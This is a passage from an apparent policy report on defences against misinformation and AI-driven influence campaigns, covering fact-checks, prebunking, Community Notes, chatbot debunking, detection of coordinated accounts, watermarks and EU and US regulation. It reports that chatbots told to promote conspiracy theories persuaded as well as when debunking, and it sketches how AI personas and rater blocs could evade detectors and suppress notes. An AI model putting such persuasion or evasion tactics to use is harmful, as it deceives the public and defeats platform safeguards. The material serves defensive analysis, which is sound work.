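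British policing after Southport shows that the pressure is real. The inspectorate wrote that the accuracy of online content often has little bearing on the risk to public safety, and that a post's nature, intent and speed should determine how vigorously the police respond. It also wanted someone to be able to remove illegal posts immediately. It acknowledged the danger of censorship, and much of what it recommended was that the police publish accurate information sooner. But a force that gives more weight to speed and intent than to accuracy has a reason to act against accurate posts too.

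Officials are also likely to make mistakes early in a crisis, when they know least. Suppose 1,000 claims are circulating, 300 of them false, and officials judge each one correctly 80 per cent of the time. If they remove every claim they judge false, they take down 240 false claims and 140 true ones. More than a third of the removed claims are true, and some of these may be the evidence that would have corrected the officials' mistakes.

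In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, Buzzell (2023) thinks democracies need to defend themselves against hostile information campaigns, and he largely rejects the objection that such defence is bound to be paternalistic. But these campaigns work by encouraging distrust and division, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate scepticism and ordinary disagreement. He worries that a government trying to suppress the campaigns could easily suppress legitimate dissent as well.

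Buzzell compares the information environment to the natural environment. In his view, regulators do better to deal with the causes of pollution than to wait for it and filter it out, even if that means interfering more. Filtering is also too slow. In October 2023, reports that Israel had attacked a hospital in Gaza set off protests and led to the cancellation of a summit within hours, before it was clear what had happened. Days later, many people rejected the emerging evidence because they distrusted its sources.

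Defenders of epistemic security can make a similar reply. Their definition covers the processes that produce and test information, so a state that silenced its critics would be damaging epistemic security, whatever it called the policy. The reply is correct under that definition, but governments can use the term without accepting the definition. Even the programme that Demos (2025) proposed, which aims partly to increase the supply of reliable news, would introduce new regulation and restrict the scope of political advertising.

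## Trials of defences: corrections, warnings and training

When officials remove false posts in a hurry, they also remove true ones. A gentler approach is to leave a claim in place and try to change how readers respond to it, by correcting it, prompting them to think before they share it, or teaching them how manipulators work. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on paid survey participants. The largest tests on a live platform have taken place on the social network X.

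### Why falling belief in lies is not enough

A lesson on fake news can appear to work just by making people call more stories false, including true ones. Suppose a group believes 70 per cent of true stories and 40 per cent of false ones. One course lowers these figures to 60 and 30 per cent, while another lowers only belief in false stories, to 30 per cent. A researcher who asked only about false stories would rate the two courses equally. But discernment, the gap between belief in true and false stories, stays at 30 points after the first course and rises to 40 after the second.

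Real interventions can have the same problem as the first course. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports survey results from 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting fake or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation as a problem. They then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

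Among Americans, fact-checks lowered the ratings of false statements by about 0.35 points, and tips for spotting fake news lowered them by 0.14. But four of the six interventions also lowered the ratings of true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points, and only the fact-checks improved discernment. In Poland, none of the interventions improved discernment, and news coverage that didn't say how common misinformation is worsened it. None of the interventions had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Most had no effect on trust in journalists, scientists or government in any of the three places.

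Discernment weights true and false stories equally, although most people see far more true ones. One of the American fact-checks, which focused on the politician behind a false claim, lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and of true statements by 0.11. If all mistakes mattered equally, it would make a reader less accurate overall if they saw more than about three true stories for every false one. A version that focused on the claim instead did not significantly lower Americans' ratings of true statements, but it did lower the ratings Poles gave them.

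Meta, which owns Facebook, helped fund the study. Hoes and colleagues originally mentioned this only in the acknowledgements, and an *Author Correction* (2024) added it to their declared interests. Meta has since stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States, so evidence that fact-checks do harm would suit the company. However, the study also found that fact-checks worked better than the alternatives.

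*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* suggests that some of the extra doubt may come from study design. If people see more false items than true ones, for example, they may learn to expect falsehoods. That explanation doesn't fit Hoes and colleagues' study well, because it used more true statements than false ones.

### Fact-checks, labels and reminders

Labels that show a fact-checker's verdict beside a post are perhaps the most heavily researched defence, according to *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025). In several survey experiments, they made people less willing to share false stories. Their effect on belief is often modest, according to the review of earlier work in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). People also tend to keep drawing conclusions from a story after it has been corrected. Someone who read that a mayor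 had been arrested may still think the mayor is somewhat dishonest after learning that the arrest never happened.

Professional fact-checkers also have trouble reaching people and winning their trust. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study in which more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking site, and surveys in which half of adults, and 70 per cent of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. Regular delivery can help fact-checks reach more people. In three field studies, people who received them by text message, WhatsApp or newspaper subscription became less susceptible to misinformation, but this works only for people willing to receive them.

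Accuracy prompts are a much lighter intervention. They remind people to consider whether a story is true, because people often share things without thinking about that. According to *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, there is convincing evidence, including a field study on Facebook and Twitter, that these prompts reduce the spread of misinformation.

Prompts seem to do less for belief than for sharing. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 749 American adults in which a prompt improved discernment by only 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.34. The two findings are compatible because the researchers asked every participant to rate how believable each claim was, so even those who received no prompt were already thinking about accuracy. A prompt adds more when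 someone is scrolling through a feed and about to share a post.

### Prebunking and media literacy

Prebunking, also called inoculation, teaches people how manipulation works before they encounter it. A short video might explain how speakers use fear or fake experts to persuade, so that viewers notice these tricks in stories no fact-checker has seen yet.

In a field study on YouTube, prebunking videos improved viewers' ability to recognise manipulation techniques, and Google has since shown such videos to millions of people. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, published in 2025, found few other field studies and none that measured whether people shared less misinformation. In one experiment on a simulated social network, prebunking reduced how much misinformation participants liked and shared.

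Pooled results on discernment conflict. The same statement cites a recent meta-analysis in which inoculation improved it, while Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of inoculation games in which players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. The underlying studies often can't resolve this because they didn't measure discernment. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covers 42 studies with 42,530 participants, but only 12 measured discernment in credibility judgments and only eight in sharing decisions.

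Effects can also be narrow. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that a lesson on judging accuracy made people slightly better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at spotting false claims for delaying climate action. The lesson made no clear difference to their judgement of true claims for delay, or of true or false claims for action.

Most prebunking lessons cover a few techniques that researchers chose themselves. Guo and colleagues instead used an AI model to help identify the techniques in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. They sorted the techniques into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30 per cent.

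In their experiment, some of the 749 participants took a lesson in which they read about the 13 groups, practised on three examples and were reminded that a persuasive technique doesn't prove a claim false. Everyone then judged 20 claims, seven true ones and 13 false ones written by AI. The lesson widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, but this was not statistically significant. The effect was clearer for claims about unfamiliar topics, where the gap grew by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. The lesson did not reduce belief in true claims.

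The reminder may be important. When Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of techniques without the reminder, the model rated true claims as less believable and its discernment halved. Honest health campaigns also quote doctors and appeal to fear, so a reader who treats every technique as a sign of lying will reject them too.

Media literacy programmes teach broader habits, such as checking a source. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which such training improved discernment in the United States and India, and a 2022 study in which it made older adults more resilient to fake news. These programmes take time and people have to choose to take part, so they may miss the small group that sees most false content. Shorter tips are easier to distribute, but they did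 not improve discernment in Hoes and colleagues' experiments.

### The rule behind Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X correct one another. A volunteer proposes a short note that adds context to a post, usually with a source, and other volunteers rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's algorithm selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful. If it used the average rating instead, a large group with one political view could publish whatever notes it liked.

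In simplified form, it explains each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average rating across the system, i_u is how generous the rater is in general, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's slant. The rater's viewpoint comes from past ratings, not from any question about politics, but in practice negative values correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. The last term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for all of this. X displays the note if i_n is above a threshold, which it originally set at 0.40.

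Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and each rater's viewpoint is either −1 (left) or +1 (right). A thousand raters on the right call a note helpful, and ten on the left call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings if f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0.3, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. X would not display this note, although 99 per cent of raters called it helpful. If 70 per cent of raters on each side call another note helpful, f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5, so X would display it.

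The real algorithm also pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

An operator with a thousand like-minded accounts therefore can't force a note onto a post. Blocking a note may be easier, because in the example a note that one side rejects stays hidden. An operator that controlled a large share of the raters on one side could in principle keep accurate notes off its own posts.

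### Fewer reposts, but often too late

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023. They compared posts whose notes became visible with a weighted mix of posts that had spread similarly until then but had no visible note. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46 per cent fewer reposts and 44 per cent fewer likes than expected. It gained only 13.5 per cent fewer views, so the notes reduced sharing and liking much more than they reduced exposure.

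Notes reduced reposts by only 11.6 per cent over a post's whole life, because most sharing had happened before the note appeared. The table shows the effect of the delay.

| Time from post to visible note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12–23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23–47 hours | 39% | 4% |
| More than 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

When a note appeared more than 47 hours after the post, views of the post grew by about 14 per cent more than expected, which suggests that a late note can draw attention to an old falsehood.

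Chuai and colleagues studied a longer period, October 2022 to June 2024, with a different method and reached similar conclusions. Notes reduced later reposts by 61 per cent and total reposts by 15 per cent. On average, posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours, but the median note took 18 hours to appear. The researchers estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52 per cent if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Notes also nearly doubled the odds that authors would delete their posts. They were less effective on political posts and on posts from accounts with many followers, the most likely sources of influential falsehoods.

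Neither study assigned notes at random. But in X's own randomised test before launch, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the posts.

Coverage is a further limit. Only 17 per cent of the posts that Slaughter and colleagues tracked received a visible note, and they could not tell how many misleading posts had no note proposed. Suppose an operator publishes 100 equally popular posts, somebody proposes a note for each, and the notes do as well as those in 2023. About 17 posts would lose 11.6 per cent of their reposts, and the campaign would lose about 2 per cent overall. Replies from hundreds of fake accounts would be even less likely to receive a visible note, because few would attract ten raters. Readers may also take a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate, but Slaughter and colleagues could not test this effect.

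### When AI began to write the notes

In September 2025 X began to let AI systems propose notes, while people still rated them. A year later X was displaying 86 per cent more notes each day, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on the system for SpaceXAI, which runs X.

In June 2026 X's own AI system, Community Writer, wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those displayed. Its proposals received only 22 per cent of ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes for a post, it was first 60 per cent of the time. Posts from its largest source of candidates had a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours for the smallest source, which contains posts that many users have asked X to check.

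Only AI systems had proposed notes for 42 per cent of posts with a visible note, and only people had for another 30 per cent. Miller and colleagues take the first figure to mean that human volunteers saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it, but some volunteers may have stopped bothering to propose notes.

An independent test supports the view that AI can write good notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Centrist raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, especially on the right. Raters were more likely to describe the AI's notes as neutral and well sourced.

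Even so, X displayed only 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. As a result, on posts with both kinds of note, the human one came first two thirds of the time and gathered more ratings. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is a problem if campaigners increasingly use AI to make their material.

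Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but the study dates from 2024, before AI wrote any notes. Now that one company's system supplies half the visible notes, a blind spot in its models would affect many posts at once. Raters can reject a bad note but can't rate one that nobody proposed. The estimates of how much notes reduce sharing also predate the AI writers, so it is unclear how much sharing the extra notes prevent.

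### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Until recently, most attempts to weaken belief in conspiracy theories had little effect. About half of the attempts reviewed in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023) used short exercises meant to put people in a particular frame of mind, such as an analytical one. Most effects of these exercises were small or very small. Exercises that made people more resistant to persuasion tactics did better, with effects of 0.3 to 0.56 standard deviations. A later pooled analysis of data from 28,000 people found modest reductions in belief, with direct fact-checking and alternative explanations among the better methods (Dolan, 2026, *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*).

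Chatbots appeared to do much better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to rebut their particular reasons, while others discussed an unrelated subject. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A reduction of that size would lower a belief rating of 80 out of 100 to about 64, so many participants probably still believed the theory, but less firmly.

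*Science* later published a warning about the study's data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and again show a reduction of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

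The effect seems to come from the evidence, not from hearing it from a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, which made no detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by ten points out of 100, or 12 per cent, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by five points. These reductions are smaller than in the original study, perhaps because the conversations had two rounds instead of three. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the conversation, and the effect persisted through most of the changes.

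Chatbots can also help while a rumour is new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among participants who held conspiratorial views of the event, those who discussed it with a chatbot believed those views less afterwards than those who discussed something else or read a fact sheet. Some analyses, but not others, found that the first group was also less likely to believe other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

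A conversation with an AI corrects a particular belief, but it doesn't seem to make people better at judging the next claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that such conversations built no lasting skill in discernment.

### The same skill in a liar's hands

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes research in which leading chatbots were instructed to argue for conspiracy theories instead of against them. On average, the chatbots were as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. This agrees with the finding that political chatbots persuade through factual claims, whether or not the claims are true.

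Other results were more encouraging. A later conversation could reverse the effect of a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory, and very large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot was debunking. Debunking shifted what people were willing to post away from conspiracy theories about three times as much as promotion shifted it towards them. A manipulator might therefore persuade many people privately but have more trouble getting them to spread the theory. One model refused most requests to promote a conspiracy theory, though an operator could choose another model.

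*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* reports an experiment in which a bot improved beliefs in a small social network. It involved 1,265 participants in late 2024, around the American presidential election. People who saw the bot's answer moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for those who saw only other people's answers. Of those with a bot, 70 per cent chose to follow it at least once, and they also chose to follow people whose beliefs were more accurate.

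On a real platform, someone would have to decide which answer the bot should treat as correct, and that person could be the manipulator. A bot that gave wrong answers might also lead people to follow others who were wrong, so its influence could continue after they stopped reading its answers.

### Surveys, live platforms and real campaigns

Most of these results come from paid surveys in which everyone received the lesson, label or conversation, and people are rarely that attentive in ordinary use. Believers are also unlikely to look for a chatbot that will argue with them. The main evidence from live platforms and daily life concerns accuracy prompts, YouTube videos, fact-check subscriptions and Community Notes. The studies of notes measure reposts and views, and Slaughter and colleagues warn that people may repost less because they don't want to publicly endorse a noted post, even if they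 still agree with it.

Effects found in surveys can fade quickly. When Hoes and colleagues contacted their American participants again after a week, the increased doubt about both false and true statements had disappeared. Most prebunking studies have not tested for fading, since 35 of the 42 in the pooled analysis measured effects immediately. The conspiracy conversations are the main exception, with an effect that lasted two months. A defence that wears off within a week may still be useful if a platform can repeat it easily, as it can with a prompt but not with a course.

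These trials measured how people responded to individual claims or posts. None tested a defence against an organised campaign, whose operators can adapt. An operator whose posts attract notes can open new accounts, switch to true but selective stories, or fill the replies with invented supporters. Fact-checks and lessons about rhetorical tricks don't address this false consensus, because each comment may be an ordinary opinion with nothing to correct.

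Researchers could test this without exposing the public to propaganda. They could build a private social network for consenting volunteers, let a team run fake accounts on it for several weeks, and randomly assign some groups to use notes, prompts or training. The team could change tactics as the defences took effect. The researchers could then measure participants' discernment and what they thought other people believed.

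## Defences through platforms, law and public institutions

Defences against false consensus need to target behaviour instead of claims, by checking who is speaking and whether the speakers are independent. A platform can establish that one person runs a thousand accounts complaining about tariffs without deciding whether tariffs are too high.

### How detectors find coordinated accounts

Detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. They compare the links and images accounts share, the wording of their posts and the times they post.

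If each of a million users shared ten of the day's 1,000 most popular links, picked at random, about one pair of users in 133 million would have at least five links in common. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so some 3,750 pairs would match that closely by coincidence. If a detector of coordinated accounts requires eight links in common, almost no pairs will match by coincidence, while accounts that follow one script will still match on all ten. Real users don't choose at random, since fans of the same football club read the same news, so a good detector has to allow for shared interests.

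AI personas weaken this signal because they don't need a common script. An operator can give each persona its own hobbies and use only one in ten of its links for the campaign. Any two personas then have at least one link in common, but so do about one in ten pairs of unrelated accounts.

The detector can still look at the whole group. A thousand personas would add 1,000 shares to a link that about 10,000 other users had shared, whereas chance would rarely add more than a few hundred. However, genuine news and protest movements also cause sudden bursts of sharing. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell these from coordinated campaigns, and expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistics of real movements. Platforms can also check for shared devices, payment details and phone numbers. These are harder to vary than prose, but outside researchers rarely see them.

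Wrongly flagging real accounts is a serious problem when fake accounts are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real ones. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones. If the platform banned them all, it would ban more real users than fake ones, and the people wrongly flagged would have trouble clearing their names.

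There is some evidence that removing accounts reduces the spread of falsehoods. Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Stefan McCabe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that less misinformation then circulated, even among remaining users who had followed the suspended accounts. But many of those accounts belonged to real enthusiasts, and the attack itself may have changed what people shared, so the result is only indirect evidence about removing fake personas.

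### Provenance records and watermarks

Cameras and editing programs can attach a provenance record to a photograph or video, showing when and how the file was made or altered, and sign it with a cryptographic key. If anyone later changes the file or the record, the signature no longer matches. The record can't show that a caption is true, and many platforms have stripped such records from uploaded files.

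Records can also make it harder for people without them to be believed. In the earlier bribery example, 500 genuine videos and 450 misleading ones circulate, so a viewer should be 53 per cent sure that any one of them is genuine. If half of the genuine videos carry a valid record and none of the misleading ones do, viewers can be almost certain of those 250, but only 36 per cent sure of each of the others. Witnesses with old phones lose credibility, and so do those who removed the record because it could help the police identify the person filming.

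Watermarks identify content as the product of an AI model. One common method for text uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary writing uses favoured words about 50 per cent of the time, and watermarked writing might use them 60 per cent of the time. A 200-word watermarked text would then have about 120 favoured words instead of 100, and ordinary writing would reach 120 less than once in 300 texts. The evidence is much weaker in a 20-word comment, which would have about 12 favoured words instead of 10, because ordinary writing reaches 12 about a quarter of the time.

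Watermarking has a serious limitation against influence operations, many of which rely on short comments. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters of a European code on marking AI content set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarking can reduce the quality of shorter texts. Anthropic has announced watermarks for future Claude models that carry no identifying information, so nobody can use them to trace a text to a person or conversation. This protects users' privacy, but the mark shows only that a text probably came from AI. It doesn't prove manipulation, since many honest people use AI to polish their writing, and an operator can avoid it by using a model that doesn't add one.

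Readers can't see most watermarks unless a platform displays a label. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a company can fully comply with a marking rule while the person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing. Visible labels do affect behaviour. One researcher whom Uuk cites points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that content is AI-generated. But that drop could hurt an honest charity's AI illustration as much as a forged video.

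### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A platform could instead limit each person to one account or a few. In a privacy-preserving version, a trusted body checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, and issues a digital credential. The platform checks that the credential is valid and unused, but doesn't learn whose it is. With a limit of one account per person, a thousand personas would require a thousand people's credentials, although an operator could still buy or steal them.

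Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity signals among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but they acknowledge drawbacks. Millions of people have no official identification, fingerprint and iris checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They therefore favour accounts that are verified but anonymous, with repeated checks to catch hijackers.

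They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. Verifying a thousand accounts by phone at 30 cents each costs an operator about $300, while a fee of a dollar a month for each account would cost $12,000 a year. That might ruin a small spam business, but a government could easily afford it. The fee would also exclude some poor users. Proof of personhood would not have stopped the Russian operators of "Dark Clark" from hiring unwitting researchers in Latin America.

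A weak identity signal can be worse than no signal at all. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy a blue tick, which had once marked a verified identity, without X meaningfully checking who they were.

### What Schroeder and colleagues propose

The article on AI swarms combines several of these ideas, though its authors don't expect any technical defence to be foolproof.

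| Proposal | How it would work | Difficulty that they concede |
|---|---|---|
| Audited detection | Platforms continuously scan for unusual coordination, and publish audits of their detectors | Attackers adapt, and governments could use the rules to punish selected platforms |
| "AI shields" | Users can choose to label, rank lower or hide posts that probably come from a swarm | Swarms could file false reports to get their opponents hidden |
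| AI Influence Observatory | Universities, charities and international bodies pool evidence and publish verified reports | It would need data about users, so they want strict limits on what it collects |
| Defensive AI agents | Clearly labelled agents warn communities that a campaign has targeted | Governments could use them against dissent, and too many could drown out human voices |
| Cutting profits | Platforms pay nothing for swarm content and ignore fake engagement when ranking posts | Platforms can profit from inflated engagement and may resist |

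The observatory would address a gap, since OpenAI can see what operators ask ChatGPT and X can see how their accounts behave, but neither can see the whole operation. Cutting the profits from false news could help even against people with no political aims. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that researchers at CETaS, part of the Alan Turing Institute, found AI had helped spread some of the false news after the Southport murders, mainly for financial gain. They want Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, to examine the advertising that pays for it.

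Nobody has tested this package of defences against a real swarm, so the case for it rests on argument. Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, but the simulations can only be as realistic as their designers' guesses about future attackers.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that roughly a tenth or more of the EU's population uses each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to civic discourse, elections and public security. They must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data, publish a record of their advertising and offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover,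 but the threshold for a ban is very high.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, along with the platforms Reddit and Roblox. OpenAI now has to assess risks such as ChatGPT repeating false claims, which chatbots have done within hours of the claims first appearing.

The Commission's 2024 election guidelines advise companies on how to meet these duties around a vote. On 10 November 2026 it published a draft revision. According to the Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, the revision would make recommender systems safer, adapt the advice to new AI tools and better protect candidates. The consultation closed on 23 November, six days before Spain's general election, and the final version had not appeared by 2 December.

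Enforcement is uneven. In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter from a Brussels research group, describes the case as concerning the design of TikTok's "For You" feed as well as the content it hosts. TikTok can still contest the finding or offer changes. According to a later issue of the newsletter, fact-checkers in Spain found that one in five of nearly 1,200 election videos on TikTok spread claims of electoral fraud, but the national regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act.

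The AI Act, a separate EU law, has banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI systems since February 2025. Its labelling duties began on 2 August 2026:

- Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.
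- Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Grosereanu (2026), in *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI*, reports that Commission guidelines published in July confirm that companies need not label every text.

A covert operator in Russia is unlikely to label anything voluntarily, so the duty on AI companies is probably more useful than the duties on publishers. It is too early to measure the effect, but Science Feedback's count of labelled posts from October 2025 can serve as a baseline.

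### The United States closes its offices

While Europe added duties, the United States dismantled most of the federal offices that dealt with foreign influence operations:

- The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, when Congress did not renew its authority. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, shut its smaller successor in April 2025.
- The Attorney General, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.
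- That month the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, suspended staff who had worked against election disinformation.
- In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts that would fold the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work into other offices.

Rubio said that the State Department's centre had worked to silence Americans, and Bondi cited the risk of "weaponization". Defenders of the offices replied that the offices mostly tracked foreign governments. Research outside government also shrank when Stanford University cut back its Internet Observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries.

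The closures probably matter most for how quickly and authoritatively fakes can be traced to their source. In October 2024 a fake video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania. Local officials denied it within hours, and the next day the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly attributed it to Russia. Two years later, private researchers traced the fake video about James Talarico. Such researchers can be just as accurate, but they cannot access intercepted communications or compel a platform to share data.

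### The seven areas in the Demos and CETaS report

The exercise about an imagined British banking panic also tested possible remedies. Seger lists the seven areas that came up in all four of the exercise's scenarios. The last column of the table gives the evidence for each area as a defence against manipulation.

| Area | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|
| Local and regional news | Some evidence that it improves local government, little about campaigns |
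| Media and information literacy | Trials with mixed results |
| Provenance of content and data | Signatures reliably reveal changes, but the effect on beliefs is less clear |
| Cybersecurity and digital infrastructure | Prevents thefts and failures that rumours could exploit |
| Management of AI risks | Mostly argument |
| Crisis protocols for platforms | Mostly argument and lessons from past crises |
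| Government and regulatory preparedness | Mostly argument and exercises |

Local news matters because residents can ask a reporter they trust when a rumour starts. In *No news is bad news*, Gollings and O Regan (2026) study false stories in local online groups and note that people increasingly get local news from social media. Advertising revenue for printed papers has fallen sharply, and many local titles have not found a stable income online. Proposed remedies include public funding and rules requiring platforms to display public-interest news more prominently.

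It is uncertain whether supporting local news would blunt a persuasion campaign. The UK government's *Local news provision and local public service performance* says that little research has explored local journalism's direct effect on local democracy. There is better evidence on a related question from the United States, where the economists Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that local governments' borrowing costs rose by about 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a newspaper closed. This suggests that lenders trust a government less when the press scrutinises it less. Prominence rules also require someone to decide which outlets deserve prominence, and a government could favour friendly ones.

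Crisis protocols are meant to shorten the period when rumours spread unchallenged, which lasted more than two hours in the Southport case. Ofcom now expects platforms to write a protocol in advance, deploy a response team during a major incident, keep a direct line to the police and review their performance afterwards, according to *The government must protect our democracy from serious information incidents* (PoliticsHome, 2026), by two Full Fact staff members.

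Full Fact goes further, proposing a national framework that would set out how severe an incident must be to trigger a response and who then does what, with a new Information Resilience Unit in charge. Writing for Demos, Perry (2026) argues in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots* that Ofcom should enforce the protocols and that platforms should not be free to choose whether to apply them.

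How much power such a framework confers would depend on how it defines a crisis. Full Fact wants the definition to cover public health and national security as well as public safety. A wider definition would have covered the pandemic, but it would also let officials use emergency arrangements for months or years. Full Fact also asks that platforms send every review to Ofcom, which would publish summaries. Outsiders could then at least see how often platforms used their protocols and whether they removed true posts.

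### When to publicise a campaign

Exposing a campaign warns the public but also spreads its message and may increase general distrust. The most useful guide to whether exposure will do more good than harm is how far the campaign has already spread.

Suppose a false story persuades one in ten people who see it. A news report about the story then reaches 500,000 people who had not heard it, and one in 1,000 of them believes it, which adds 500 believers. The report also changes the minds of a quarter of the people the story had persuaded. If the story had reached 2,000 people, the report corrects 50 and does more harm than good. If it had reached 2 million, the report corrects 50,000. The two effects balance if the story had reached 20,000 people.

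Investigators can use the Breakout Scale as a rough measure of how far a campaign has spread. When real users have not picked up a campaign, alerting only the platform, other investigators and the people whom the operators impersonated is often better than alerting everyone. Platforms can also contact only those who saw the material. In January 2018, Twitter notified about 1.4 million users who had followed or interacted with accounts run by the Russian Internet Research Agency.

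Reach should not be the only criterion for deciding when to answer a campaign publicly. A fake video that appears two days before an election may need an immediate response even if few people have seen it, because waiting for it to spread would leave no time for one. Some campaign operators welcome exposure, so a public report should state the campaign's scale and help readers recognise the fakes.

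Someone has to decide whether to warn voters about interference, and a government has an interest in the outcome of an election. Demos proposed in 2025 that Britain create a mechanism for calling out suspected foreign influence in elections. Canada already has one. A panel of five senior civil servants can warn voters if interference threatens a free and fair election. It made no announcement in 2019 or 2021, although intelligence agencies had seen signs of interference in both years. A high threshold prevents needless alarm, but when the panel makes no announcement, voters can't tell whether there was no interference or whether it fell just below the threshold. During the 2025 campaign, a separate government task force publicly described a China-linked operation on WeChat that focused on the prime minister, Mark Carney, but did not suggest that the election was compromised.

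### The free-speech objection

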